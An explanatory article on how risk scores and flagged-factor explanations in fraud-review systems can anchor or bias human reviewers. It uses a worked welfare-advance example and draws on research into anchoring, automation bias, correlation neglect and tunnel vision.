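# Explanations and cognitive bias in human review of fraud flags

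## How a flagged case reaches a human reviewer

Fraud review means deciding whether a suspicious payment, insurance claim or benefit application is fraudulent. Banks, insurers and public agencies receive far more cases than their staff could read, so many of them first run a statistical model that gives each case a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent. Some cases then go to a reviewer (an analyst, caseworker or auditor), who opens the file and decides. Many systems also show the reviewer the flagged factors, a short list of the features that raised the risk score. This list may help the reviewer notice that the model is wrong, but it may also lead the reviewer to decide before reading the file.

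### From application to decision

In an invented example with invented numbers, an applicant asks a welfare agency for an advance on a first benefit payment. The applicant submits the request late at night, lists a bank account that is two weeks old, and gives an address that differs from the one in another government record. Of all the requests the agency receives, 2% are fraudulent (the base rate). The model estimates that this request has about a 20% chance of being fraudulent.

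Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a process of this kind for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, a classifier takes live claim data and outputs a probability of fraud. High-risk requests for advances go to an employee, who reads the available information and approves or declines them before the department pays any money. The department once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and its fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), rejects universal checking as inefficient and a burden on honest claimants. Honest claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one extra day. Few cases end in refusal; Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*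 puts the number at around 7,000 over three years.

Payments move faster than DWP requests and involve more parties. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) describes the usual flow in retail banking. A model scores the transaction, business rules use the score, and the system may then send an alert, usually to the customer's phone. Specialists handle the alerts that customers ignore and those that the automated route cannot resolve. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studies an online retailer where analysts accept or decline only the payments whose scores fall inside a "review band", where the model is least certain. A flag at DWP therefore marks a request the model rates as high risk, while a flag at the retailer marks a payment the model could not confidently classify.

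A case goes to review if its score is above a chosen threshold. Setting the threshold too high lets fraud through, while setting it too low flags honest customers and creates more alerts than the team has time to review. Shen and Kurshan report that banks then drop alerts unread, sometimes well over 30% of the team's capacity. Staffing therefore affects the threshold about as much as suspicion does. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, sets its threshold so that the alerts would fill the time of exactly five analysts. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) instead estimates staffing from the number of alerts. About 255 alerts a day would need 12 to 14 people, while a simple rule-based system would produce some 533,000 a day, more than any team could review. Both calculations rest on guesses about how long a review takes, six minutes in one and twenty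 in the other. A well-staffed agency might send the invented request, at 20%, to a reviewer, while an understaffed one might pay it without review.

A score of 20% can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about one in five cases with that score turn out to be fraudulent. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) warn that raw scores are often poorly calibrated and can mislead the people who read them. Even with perfect calibration, a reviewer should expect to clear four out of five cases scored at 20%.

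DWP counts a referral as correct when the caseworker declines the payment, and it builds the model from the outcomes of past payment requests. If a caseworker wrongly declines a payment, the referral still counts as correct, and the case adds a false example to the data for the model's next version.

### Where the flagged factors come from

Feature attribution methods divide a model's score among the features of the case. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a model that adds up each feature's contribution. Such models usually work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because contributions can be added on that scale while the resulting probability stays between 0% and 100%. A 2% base rate means odds of 2 to 98, and the logarithm of 2/98 is about −3.9. In the invented case, the three features add 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 to that.

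| Step | Contribution | Running log-odds | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | −3.89 | 2% |
| New bank account | +1.4 | −2.49 | 8% |
| Address mismatch | +0.8 | −1.69 | 16% |
| Late-night application | +0.3 | −1.39 | 20% |

The reviewer's screen would show the three entries of the second column and their labels as the flagged factors, perhaps as bars of different lengths. Percentages would work less well because a factor's percentage contribution depends on its position in the list. The late hour seems to add four percentage points when it comes last, but it would add less than one if it came first. Its contribution in log-odds is 0.3 in either position.

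Real fraud models rarely have weights that can be read off like this. In the case study in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018), the Dutch insurer Achmea scored sick-leave policies with 100 random forests of 500 decision trees each. A separate method has to produce the list for models like these.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average score. It then adds the case's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The size of a change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages are the features' contributions, and they always add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score. In an additive model with independent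 features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between this case's value and the average value. If one applicant in ten has a new account and the weight is 1.56, a new account contributes 1.56 × 0.9, or about 1.4. An old account contributes about −0.16, which is slightly in the applicant's favour.

Because the contributions on the screen are averages, a reviewer can't tell from them whether a feature adds to the score on its own or only alongside another. Suppose that in a different model a new account alone adds 0.6, an address mismatch alone adds nothing, and the two together add 2.2. If the account comes first, it gets 0.6 and the mismatch gets 1.6. If the mismatch comes first, the mismatch gets nothing and the account gets 2.2. The averages are 1.4 for the account and 0.8 for the mismatch, the same as in the additive model. If the bank then confirms that the account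 is years old, the mismatch still adds 0.8 under the additive model but nothing under the other.

SHAP also has more than one version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method's uniqueness proof holds only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be unknown, and that this choice has consequences. One could fill in the missing address field from all applicants, or only from applicants who also have new accounts. People who have just moved often have both a new account and an out-of-date address on record, so the two choices can give different lists for the same request.

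*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces another method, LIME. LIME generates thousands of altered copies of the case, for example with an older account or a matching address, and runs the fraud model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a few features and counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They describe how the fraud model behaves near this one case, and may do so badly if that behaviour is complicated even there.

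The list describes how the model reached its score, whichever method produces it, and is not evidence of guilt. "New bank account, +1.4" means that the model gives higher scores to requests with new accounts, most likely because new accounts were associated with fraud in past data. The reviewer has to check the file to find out whether this applicant opened the account to receive stolen money or because the old bank closed its local branch. When Collaris and colleagues showed their explanations to five fraud experts at Achmea, the experts mistook the correlations for causes.

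### Four biases that a flag can set off

Anchoring occurs when a value or suggestion seen first shifts a later judgement more than its information warrants. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes it as relying too heavily on an initial piece of information, even when later information shows it to be irrelevant or wrong. A decent risk score carries information, so a reviewer should move towards it, but only as far as that information justifies. Suppose the whole file, including the score, supports a 5% chance of fraud, but a reviewer who saw "20%" first estimates 12%. The extra seven percentage points are anchoring. A score of 1% at the top of the screen could similarly pull down a judgement that should be high.

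Unlike anchoring, which needs only a starting value, confirmation bias requires an existing belief. A poster by the Innocence Project (2017), an American group that works to overturn wrongful convictions, defines it as selectively seeking, recalling, weighting or interpreting information in ways that support what one already believes. For example, a reviewer who has begun to suspect an applicant might ring the bank about the new account but not the landlord about the address, and might interpret a vague answer from the applicant as evasion.

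Tunnel vision occurs in investigations, usually among several people over some time. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision* describes it as a "single-minded and overly narrow focus" on one theory that colours how people evaluate information and act on it. *Understanding Tunnel Vision*, also from the Service, explains that legal scholars usually treat confirmation bias as one element of tunnel vision, which narrows the inquiry to a single target while confirmation bias filters incoming evidence. Findley and Scott, in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, add that the pressures of an institutional role can make the natural tendency worse. In the benefit case, a fraud unit might decide early that it has found a stolen identity, spend three weeks looking for the thief, and never check whether the government's own address record was out of date.

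Automation bias differs from other biases in that the suggestion comes from a machine, whose output the reviewer favours over available information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses two terms from earlier research for the resulting errors. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when a reviewer declines a request because the system flagged it, even though the file contains a signed tenancy agreement for the new address. An error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not point out. This can also happen in a flagged case, when a reviewer clears each of the three flagged factors but overlooks a forged payslip that was not among them.

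One way to distinguish the four biases is by what would remove each one. Hiding the score removes the anchor, though the reviewer may still suspect an applicant whose file is in the fraud queue. If the reviewer believes that a colleague referred the case, automation bias no longer applies, but confirmation bias can persist. A new investigator with no stake in the stolen-identity theory might break the tunnel vision, but would be just as susceptible to anchoring on a score at the top of the page.

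Any of these biases can lead to over-reliance, accepting the model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance, rejecting the output when it is right, is also a danger in fraud work. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid, and a reviewer who has cleared four flagged requests in a row may not read the fifth closely.

### What a screen can reveal

An agency may tell reviewers only that a case was flagged. If the agency's threshold is 10%, they then know that the case scored at least 10%. An agency can also withhold the fact that a case was flagged. DWP mixes randomly chosen control cases into the queue and does not tell its staff which referrals came from the model.

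The risk score indicates how suspicious the case is. The flagged factors show the reviewer where to look, but they don't add to the probability of fraud, because the score already reflects them. A reviewer who starts at 20% and goes higher because the account is new counts the account's age twice.

Evidence against fraud is either a feature that lowered the score or a fact that was never in the model's data, such as the tenancy agreement. A screen that lists only the features that raised the score will look incriminating for every applicant, however much other features lowered it. Jesus and colleagues showed analysts the six largest contributions to each score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. In the user study for *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool for analysts who investigate computer intrusions, the screen showed evidence for and against each type of attack and didn't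 recommend any of them.

A designer can show the flag, the score or the factors without the others, though reviewers can usually infer the flag from the score. When a study adds the score and the factors to the screen together, researchers cannot tell which of them changed the reviewers' decisions. Jesus and colleagues therefore added them in stages.

### Why show the reasons, and why worry

The most obvious argument for explanations is that they could save time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that financial-crime teams spend about 27% of their hours on false alarms. With only a score, the Achmea experts had to investigate each case by hand to see whether the suspicion held up, and they thought the explanations would speed up their work considerably. Some banks now go further and have AI agents gather the evidence on each alert. *How FNBO uses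 agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that one bank in Omaha says this halves its research time. That saving comes from automated evidence gathering, though, which gives reviewers much more than a list of flagged factors does.

Explanations can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that was right 94% of the time on held-out documents. Explanations of its predictions showed that it distinguished atheist from Christian newsgroup posts partly by the word "Posting", which appears in message headers and has nothing to do with religion. Nobody could have seen this from the accuracy figure alone, which is a strong argument for showing explanations to the people who build and audit models. A caseworker with one file has a harder job, because a factor can be sensible in general but wrong about this applicant, and the caseworker can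 only discover that from the file.

The explanation for an alert can also become part of the written record. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* describes a system that gives staff an explanation with each alert, which they can paste into the suspicious-transaction report they send to the authorities. Such records can hurt the institution that keeps them. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may shape later lawsuits over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment.

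Reviewers may find an explanation persuasive even when it is wrong. Sharma had a language-model agent investigate the cases a fraud classifier was uncertain about and write up a verdict. On a balanced sample, the agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale for each of these errors. At Achmea, Collaris and colleagues applied three explanation techniques, which identified different features as important. The fraud team still trusted the explanations and did not question them, even when the researchers provoked the team to do so. That case study did not measure decisions. Jesus and colleagues did, and found that three analysts worked faster with scores and explanations but were no more accurate than with the transaction data alone.

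The effect of a stated reason on the reviewer may depend largely on how easy it is to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task unaided. The flagged factors in the benefit case differ a lot in how easy they are to check. The reviewer could clear up the address mismatch with a five-minute call to the landlord. For the late-night application, the reviewer can only confirm from the timestamp that it arrived late at night.

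## When following the model's reasons is a mistake

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious after seeing a risk score of 20% may be right to do so. If the score is well calibrated, fraud is ten times as likely in this request as in an average one, and ignoring the score would be a mistake. To call an influence a bias, one has to show that it moved the reviewer further than the information justified, or in the wrong direction.

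Whether following the model's reasons is a mistake depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to describing people as anchored on AI advice in an experiment where participants were told the AI was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy was around 60%. People who believed the figure had good reason to follow the advice.

The usual benchmark is an ideal reviewer who knows how common fraud is and how strongly each piece of evidence points to it, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real people with a decision-maker of this kind. They attribute part of the shortfall to people siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to siding with it in the wrong cases.

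The second kind of loss can be large even when the overall rate of agreement looks sensible. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests scored at 20%, of which 200 are fraudulent, and declines 200. Every decision is correct if those are the fraudulent ones, but only 60% are correct if they are all honest. The agreement rate is 20% in both cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which people follow two-thirds of the recommendations of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

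### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who counts the new bank account again, when the score already includes it, can raise the estimate a great deal. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the account's contribution of 1.4 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about four. Multiplying by four again makes the odds about even, or 50%. The address mismatch multiplies the odds by 2.2 and the late hour by 1.35, so a reviewer who counts all three factors again reaches odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%.

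This arithmetic treats each contribution as a log likelihood ratio, which compares how common a feature is in fraudulent and in honest requests. A contribution of 1.4 means that new accounts are about four times as common among fraudulent requests. The arithmetic also assumes that the three factors are independent within each group, so honest applicants with new accounts are no more likely than other honest applicants to have an address mismatch. People who have just moved are more likely to have both, which breaks that assumption and would change the exact figures. A reviewer who counts incriminating evidence twice would still overestimate the probability of fraud.

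The reviewer can make this mistake without seeing any flagged factors, because the account is in the file. Listing the factors next to the score might make the mistake more likely if the reviewer takes them for additional evidence, or less likely if the list makes clear what the score includes.

Economists call the error correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container from the reports of four computers. One group saw the four computers' independent estimates, while the other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's, so both groups had the same information. In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Averaging the second group's numbers without correcting for the repetition gives 9.88, because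 they all include computer A's 12. Most people in that group either corrected almost completely or hardly at all.

The error nearly disappeared when people had only two numbers to combine, and most people avoided it after working with both this simple version of the task and the complicated one. An on-screen note that the score already includes the listed factors might therefore help reviewers, although a thick case file is more like the complicated version.

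Professionals make the mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities but not its reasons. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance. Seeing them helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists made two errors. They treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray, and they gave it only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

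Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, found a similar underweighting among online workers answering multiple-choice questions, though the workers did not ignore the overlap completely. Only about 7% to 13% of the AI's evidence duplicated what they already had, whereas in the benefit case the reviewer can find all three of the model's suspicious features in the file.

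Giving the score too little weight can partly offset the error of counting its factors twice. A reviewer who starts from the base rate, gives the score a quarter of its proper weight and then counts the three factors in full arrives at about 32%. That is too high, but much closer to the correct 20% than the 75% the reviewer would reach by giving the score its full weight. Training this reviewer to trust the score, without explaining that it already reflects the three factors, would make the estimate worse. Kong and colleagues similarly conclude that some distrust protects accuracy when a weak AI system mostly repeats what the human already knows.

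### Biased search and biased reading

A reviewer who counts each piece of evidence only once can still go wrong by checking only the listed factors. Suppose the file contains a signed tenancy agreement of a kind that is five times as common among honest applicants as among fraudulent ones. Reading it would lower the estimated probability of fraud from 20% to about 5%. A reviewer who confirms only that the account is new and that the application came in at night stays at 20%, and declines or refers an application that the full file would have cleared. Starting with the listed factors is not a bias in itself, since they may be the quickest to check, but treating them as the whole investigation is a mistake.

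A reviewer can also go wrong by finding an ambiguous document suspicious because the model flagged the case. Suppose an honest applicant and a fraudster are equally likely to give a vague answer about a previous address. The answer should then not change the estimated probability of fraud. If the reviewer treats it as twice as likely to come from a fraudster, the estimate rises from 20% to 33%. Three such readings would raise it from 20% to 67%.

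Biased search shows up in a log of which documents the reviewer opened. To detect biased reading, researchers would have to give the same document to people who have seen the flag and people who haven't, and compare their interpretations.

### What a visible reason can add

Suppose the landlord confirms the applicant's address, and the government record proves to be out of date. A reviewer who has only the score cannot tell how much of the 20% came from the mismatch. With the list, the reviewer can subtract the mismatch's 0.8, which lowers the estimate to about 10%, or slightly less if a matching address counts in the applicant's favour. This works only when each factor contributes separately.

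Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation calculated from a case's features and the model's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it only rearranges information the reasoner could use without help. Real reviewers don't know how much a two-week-old account matters, and few could work out what the score would have been with a different address. An explanation can help them by making up for these limits, so the case for showing reasons has to rest on how people actually use them.

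Reviewers can also discount the model's reasons too much. If night-time applications are more often fraudulent, a reviewer who dismisses the late-night application as a silly reason for suspicion ignores real evidence. An error in the record is a much better reason to discount a flag than the reviewer's sense that the model's reason is unconvincing.

### Whether a display improves decisions

Whether these gains outweigh the errors depends on how often the flags are right. Call the share of correct flags *q*. Suppose reviewers agree with a correct flag at rate *x* and with a wrong one at rate *y*. Their accuracy is *qx* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *y*). If a new display raises agreement by *a* when the flag is right and by *b* when it is wrong, accuracy changes by

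*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*.

In the benefit example, *q* is 0.2. If agreement with correct flags and agreement with wrong flags both rise by 10 percentage points, accuracy falls by 6 points (2 − 8 = −6). To keep accuracy unchanged, the display would have to raise agreement with correct flags four times as much as agreement with wrong ones. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 flagged requests, using invented agreement rates.

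| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests declined, out of 200 | 140 | 160 |
| Honest requests declined, out of 800 | 80 | 160 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 860 | 800 |
| Share of all flagged requests declined | 22% | 32% |

The same reaction to a display can help with one model and do harm with another. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications as well as its overall advice. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

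Showing the separate assessments raised the share of trials in which people correctly followed the AI from 50.8% to 58.0%. The share in which they correctly overrode it fell from 10.9% to 8.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that accuracy rose by 9.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 8 points when it was wrong, for an overall gain of 5.2 points. If fraud reviewers reacted in the same way to flags that are right 20% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about 4.5 points. A display that improves accuracy in a study with an accurate AI could therefore reduce it in a fraud queue.

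Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are rarely equally bad. In the table, reviewers with the display stop 20 more frauds and refuse 80 more honest applicants. That is worth it only if a missed fraud does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This is hard to argue for a first benefit payment, because a missed fraud loses the agency one advance, while a wrongful refusal leaves an honest applicant without the same sum and under suspicion. A bank that only delays a payment to make a phone call might reasonably accept the trade.

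How sure a reviewer should be before declining a request also depends on the harm each kind of error causes. In the decision rule that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person should act when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a wrongful refusal is twice as harmful as a missed fraud, the reviewer should decline only when the odds of fraud are above 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A request with a 20% probability of fraud is well below that threshold, but a reviewer who counts all three factors twice reaches 75% and declines it.

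### When decisions become training data

DWP counts a flag as correct whenever the reviewer declines the request, so the model looks better the more its flags influence reviewers. An agency using this measure would draw the wrong conclusion from the table. The model's apparent success rate rises from 22% to 32% after the display is introduced, even though 20% of the flagged requests are fraudulent in both columns and reviewers make more mistakes with the display.

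Retraining can make this worse. All declined requests enter the training data as fraud, but half of the 320 declined with the display are honest, compared with 36% of the 220 declined without it. If reviewers declined these applicants because of the listed factors, the next model will probably give new accounts more weight. The next group of reviewers would then see a higher score and a longer bar beside "new bank account". Frauds that the model did not flag may never be investigated, so the data does not correct the model for the kinds of fraud it misses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases that someone chose to follow up. Control cases add requests that the model did not select, but a reviewer who wrongly declines one still mislabels it.

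Hiding a model's output later may not fully undo its influence. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with AI advice. One of the two AI models was trained on far too many dengue cases. As people worked with that model, they chose dengue more often even in their first answers, before seeing its advice on the patient. The researchers added this analysis over time after registering their plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. If fraud reviewers learn in the same way, the labels they produce unaided after months with a model would still reflect its influence.

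### What a valid test needs

An experiment therefore needs cases whose true status does not depend on the decisions it is testing. Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most of the conditions in their X-rays, so they used the averaged judgements of five experienced specialists who took no part in the experiment. Fraud researchers could use a similar panel that sees the full file but not the model's output. They could also write files with a known answer, or use cases that later evidence settled, although those cases may be unusually clear.

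The cases must include plenty of wrong flags, and the results for right and wrong flags must be reported separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to do so. By a standard calculation with 80% power, detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 10% to 20% takes about 200 decisions on wrongly flagged files in each group, and more if each reviewer handles many files. von Felten and colleagues showed people equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, which makes both effects easier to measure. Applying such results to a real queue requires using that queue's own *q* in the formula and assuming that people react similarly when wrong flags are more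 common.

Measuring the effects of the score and the factors separately requires different groups of reviewers. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. For fraud review, one group could see only the file, a second could also see that the model flagged it, a third could see the score as well, and a fourth could see all of this plus the factors. If the fourth group declines more fraudulent requests than the third but no more honest ones, the factors have helped. If it declines more of both equally, the factors have made reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling fraudulent requests from honest ones.

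Finally, a study should show reviewers the flag at the point where they would see it in real work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide alone before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 relied on novices. Fraud reviewers usually know that a case is suspicious before they open it. If they see the list of factors only after reading the whole file, the study can't show whether the list would have narrowed their search. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart.

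## Experiments on anchoring and tunnel vision without AI advice

Most of the evidence that a flag could bias a reviewer comes from experiments without a fraud model. Psychologists have tested the effects of similar information, mostly in courts, police work and forensic laboratories. They have studied random numbers, which resemble a risk score in some ways; accusations against a suspect, which resemble a flagged factor; and places on a list of candidates, which resemble the flag itself.

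### How an anchor might work

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people watch a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. People typically answered 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. This 20-point difference means that the irrelevant number shifted estimates by more than a third of the 55-point gap on the wheel.

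They also gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. People were given no anchor and presumably extrapolated from their first few multiplications. A reviewer could likewise extrapolate from the first lines of a file, even on a screen with no risk score.

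Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, finds it too high or too low, and moves towards more plausible values until one seems acceptable. Someone who would accept any figure from 25% to 45% would therefore stop at 45% when starting from 65%, and at 25% when starting from 10%.

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, objected that adjustment from an anchor cannot explain the effect of an anchor that is plausible from the start. In an earlier experiment, suggested prices between $65,900 and $83,900 had influenced estimates of the value of a house listed at $74,900. All these prices were believable, so people had no reason to begin adjusting. A risk score of 20% is also believable.

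Their own explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering a possible answer makes facts that fit it easier to recall. Someone who doesn't know the length of the Mississippi and is asked "Is it longer or shorter than 3,000 miles?" considers whether it could be 3,000 miles long. People tend to test a possibility by looking for facts that fit it, so this person might picture a river running the whole length of the United States. After a question about 200 miles, the same person might picture one crossing Louisiana. When asked for the actual length, people rely on the facts they can recall most easily, which are the ones they have just used.

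To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students questions such as whether Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a high anchor (150 metres) or a low one (25 metres). Some students then estimated its height and others its width. If the number alone caused the effect, it should have shifted both answers equally. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions were about the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when they were about different dimensions. With eight students in each group, these effect sizes are rough.

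Only selective accessibility predicts that a flagged factor could anchor a reviewer without any number. Adjustment needs a starting value on the scale of the answer, and "new bank account" isn't one. But a reviewer who considers whether the new account points to fraud may think of reasons a thief would open one, and those reasons will then be the easiest to recall when the reviewer decides. The effect might be small if the reviewer would have thought of them anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, argue that a comparison has no additional influence when it brings to mind only what the main question would have by itself.

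Neither explanation has held up well. If people adjust step by step from an anchor, giving them less time should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this effect in four studies with 898 people and did not find it. In one study, people estimated river lengths after seeing hints of double or half the true figure. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than the low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. People with the limit finished in half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. For selective accessibility, FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in a record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a key study, a failed attempt by Harris and colleagues in 2019.

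*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer theory, scale distortion, in which an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their beliefs. A judge who has just heard "34 months" might find 30 months less severe without thinking any worse of the defendant. If the theory is right, a reviewer who has seen a high score might write down a higher probability of fraud and still approve the same requests they would have approved anyway.

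Röseler and colleagues found a hint of this. Anchoring disappeared in the study where people only had to choose between two options, in a task about the numbers of b's and d's in a grid. Counting letters is very different from reading a benefit file, but approving or declining a request is also a choice between two options.

### Sentencing by dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found that random numbers influenced legal professionals even when they had a case file in front of them. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews these experiments in detail. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. The higher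 demand led to higher sentences.

To remove any doubt about where the number came from, the researchers had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by throwing dice loaded to give a three or a nine. The lawyers also gave higher sentences after the higher number, although 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision. Across this line of research, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in being more certain of their sentences.

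The effect can be large. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. Both demands came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. The difference in sentences was roughly a third of the difference in demands, a proportion similar to that in the wheel of fortune experiment.

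In the final experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. If a risk score works in the same way, a reviewer who sees 20% will find reasons for suspicion more easily than one who sees 2%, even if the screen lists no factors. A study that compares a score alone with a score plus factors would then underestimate how much selective thinking the whole display causes, because the score alone already causes some of it.

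Later reviews confirm that anchoring is real but varies widely. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average shift of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after correcting for publication bias. Almost 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was random, when people saw it only incidentally, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, finds a moderate effect, smaller than the first experiments suggested.

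Bystranowski and colleagues found 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. In the studies with a control group, an anchor shifted judgements by 0.58 standard deviations. If the judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a high anchor gave a higher figure than about 72% of those who saw none. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect its influence. The evidence on expertise weakens the claim, based on the dice experiments, that experience makes no difference.

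An agency could not easily solve the problem by hiring people who resist anchors, because current tests do not reliably identify them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found this using more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. Adding a second number may not help much either. In court, a low figure from the defence has some effect but does not substantially reduce the influence of the first demand, according to a passage from the legal meta-analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*. Printing the 2% base rate beside a 20% score might have a similarly limited effect, although the base rate is a fact, unlike a lawyer's demand.

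### From one suspicion to a whole case

Anchoring can happen in a single judgement, whereas tunnel vision builds up over an investigation. Findley and Scott illustrate tunnel vision with the case of Marvin Anderson, who was convicted of rape and robbery in 1982. Police, prosecutors and courts concentrated on Anderson and disregarded strong evidence against another man, until DNA testing proved Anderson innocent.

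Each stage of such a case builds on the previous one. The police settle on a suspect and collect evidence about that person, so the prosecutor receives a file with little about anyone else. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada warns that police and prosecutors who work together without testing their theory reinforce each other's selective reading of the evidence. It also concludes that education and conscious effort alone cannot prevent tunnel vision. Findley and Scott add that the justice system sometimes teaches or even requires this narrowing as a matter of policy, so an official can make the problem worse while following the rules.

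In *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, Rossmo (2021) describes the critical moment as a premature shift from investigating the evidence to investigating a suspect. Ideally, detectives analyse all available evidence before turning to suspects. A fraud reviewer cannot work in that order, because the queue supplies a named applicant before the reviewer has seen any evidence.

Cases like Anderson's show how tunnel vision develops but not how often an early theory misleads investigators. Findley and Scott started with more than 170 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned. The early theory was wrong in all of them, and such a collection excludes cases in which investigators quickly settled on the right person.

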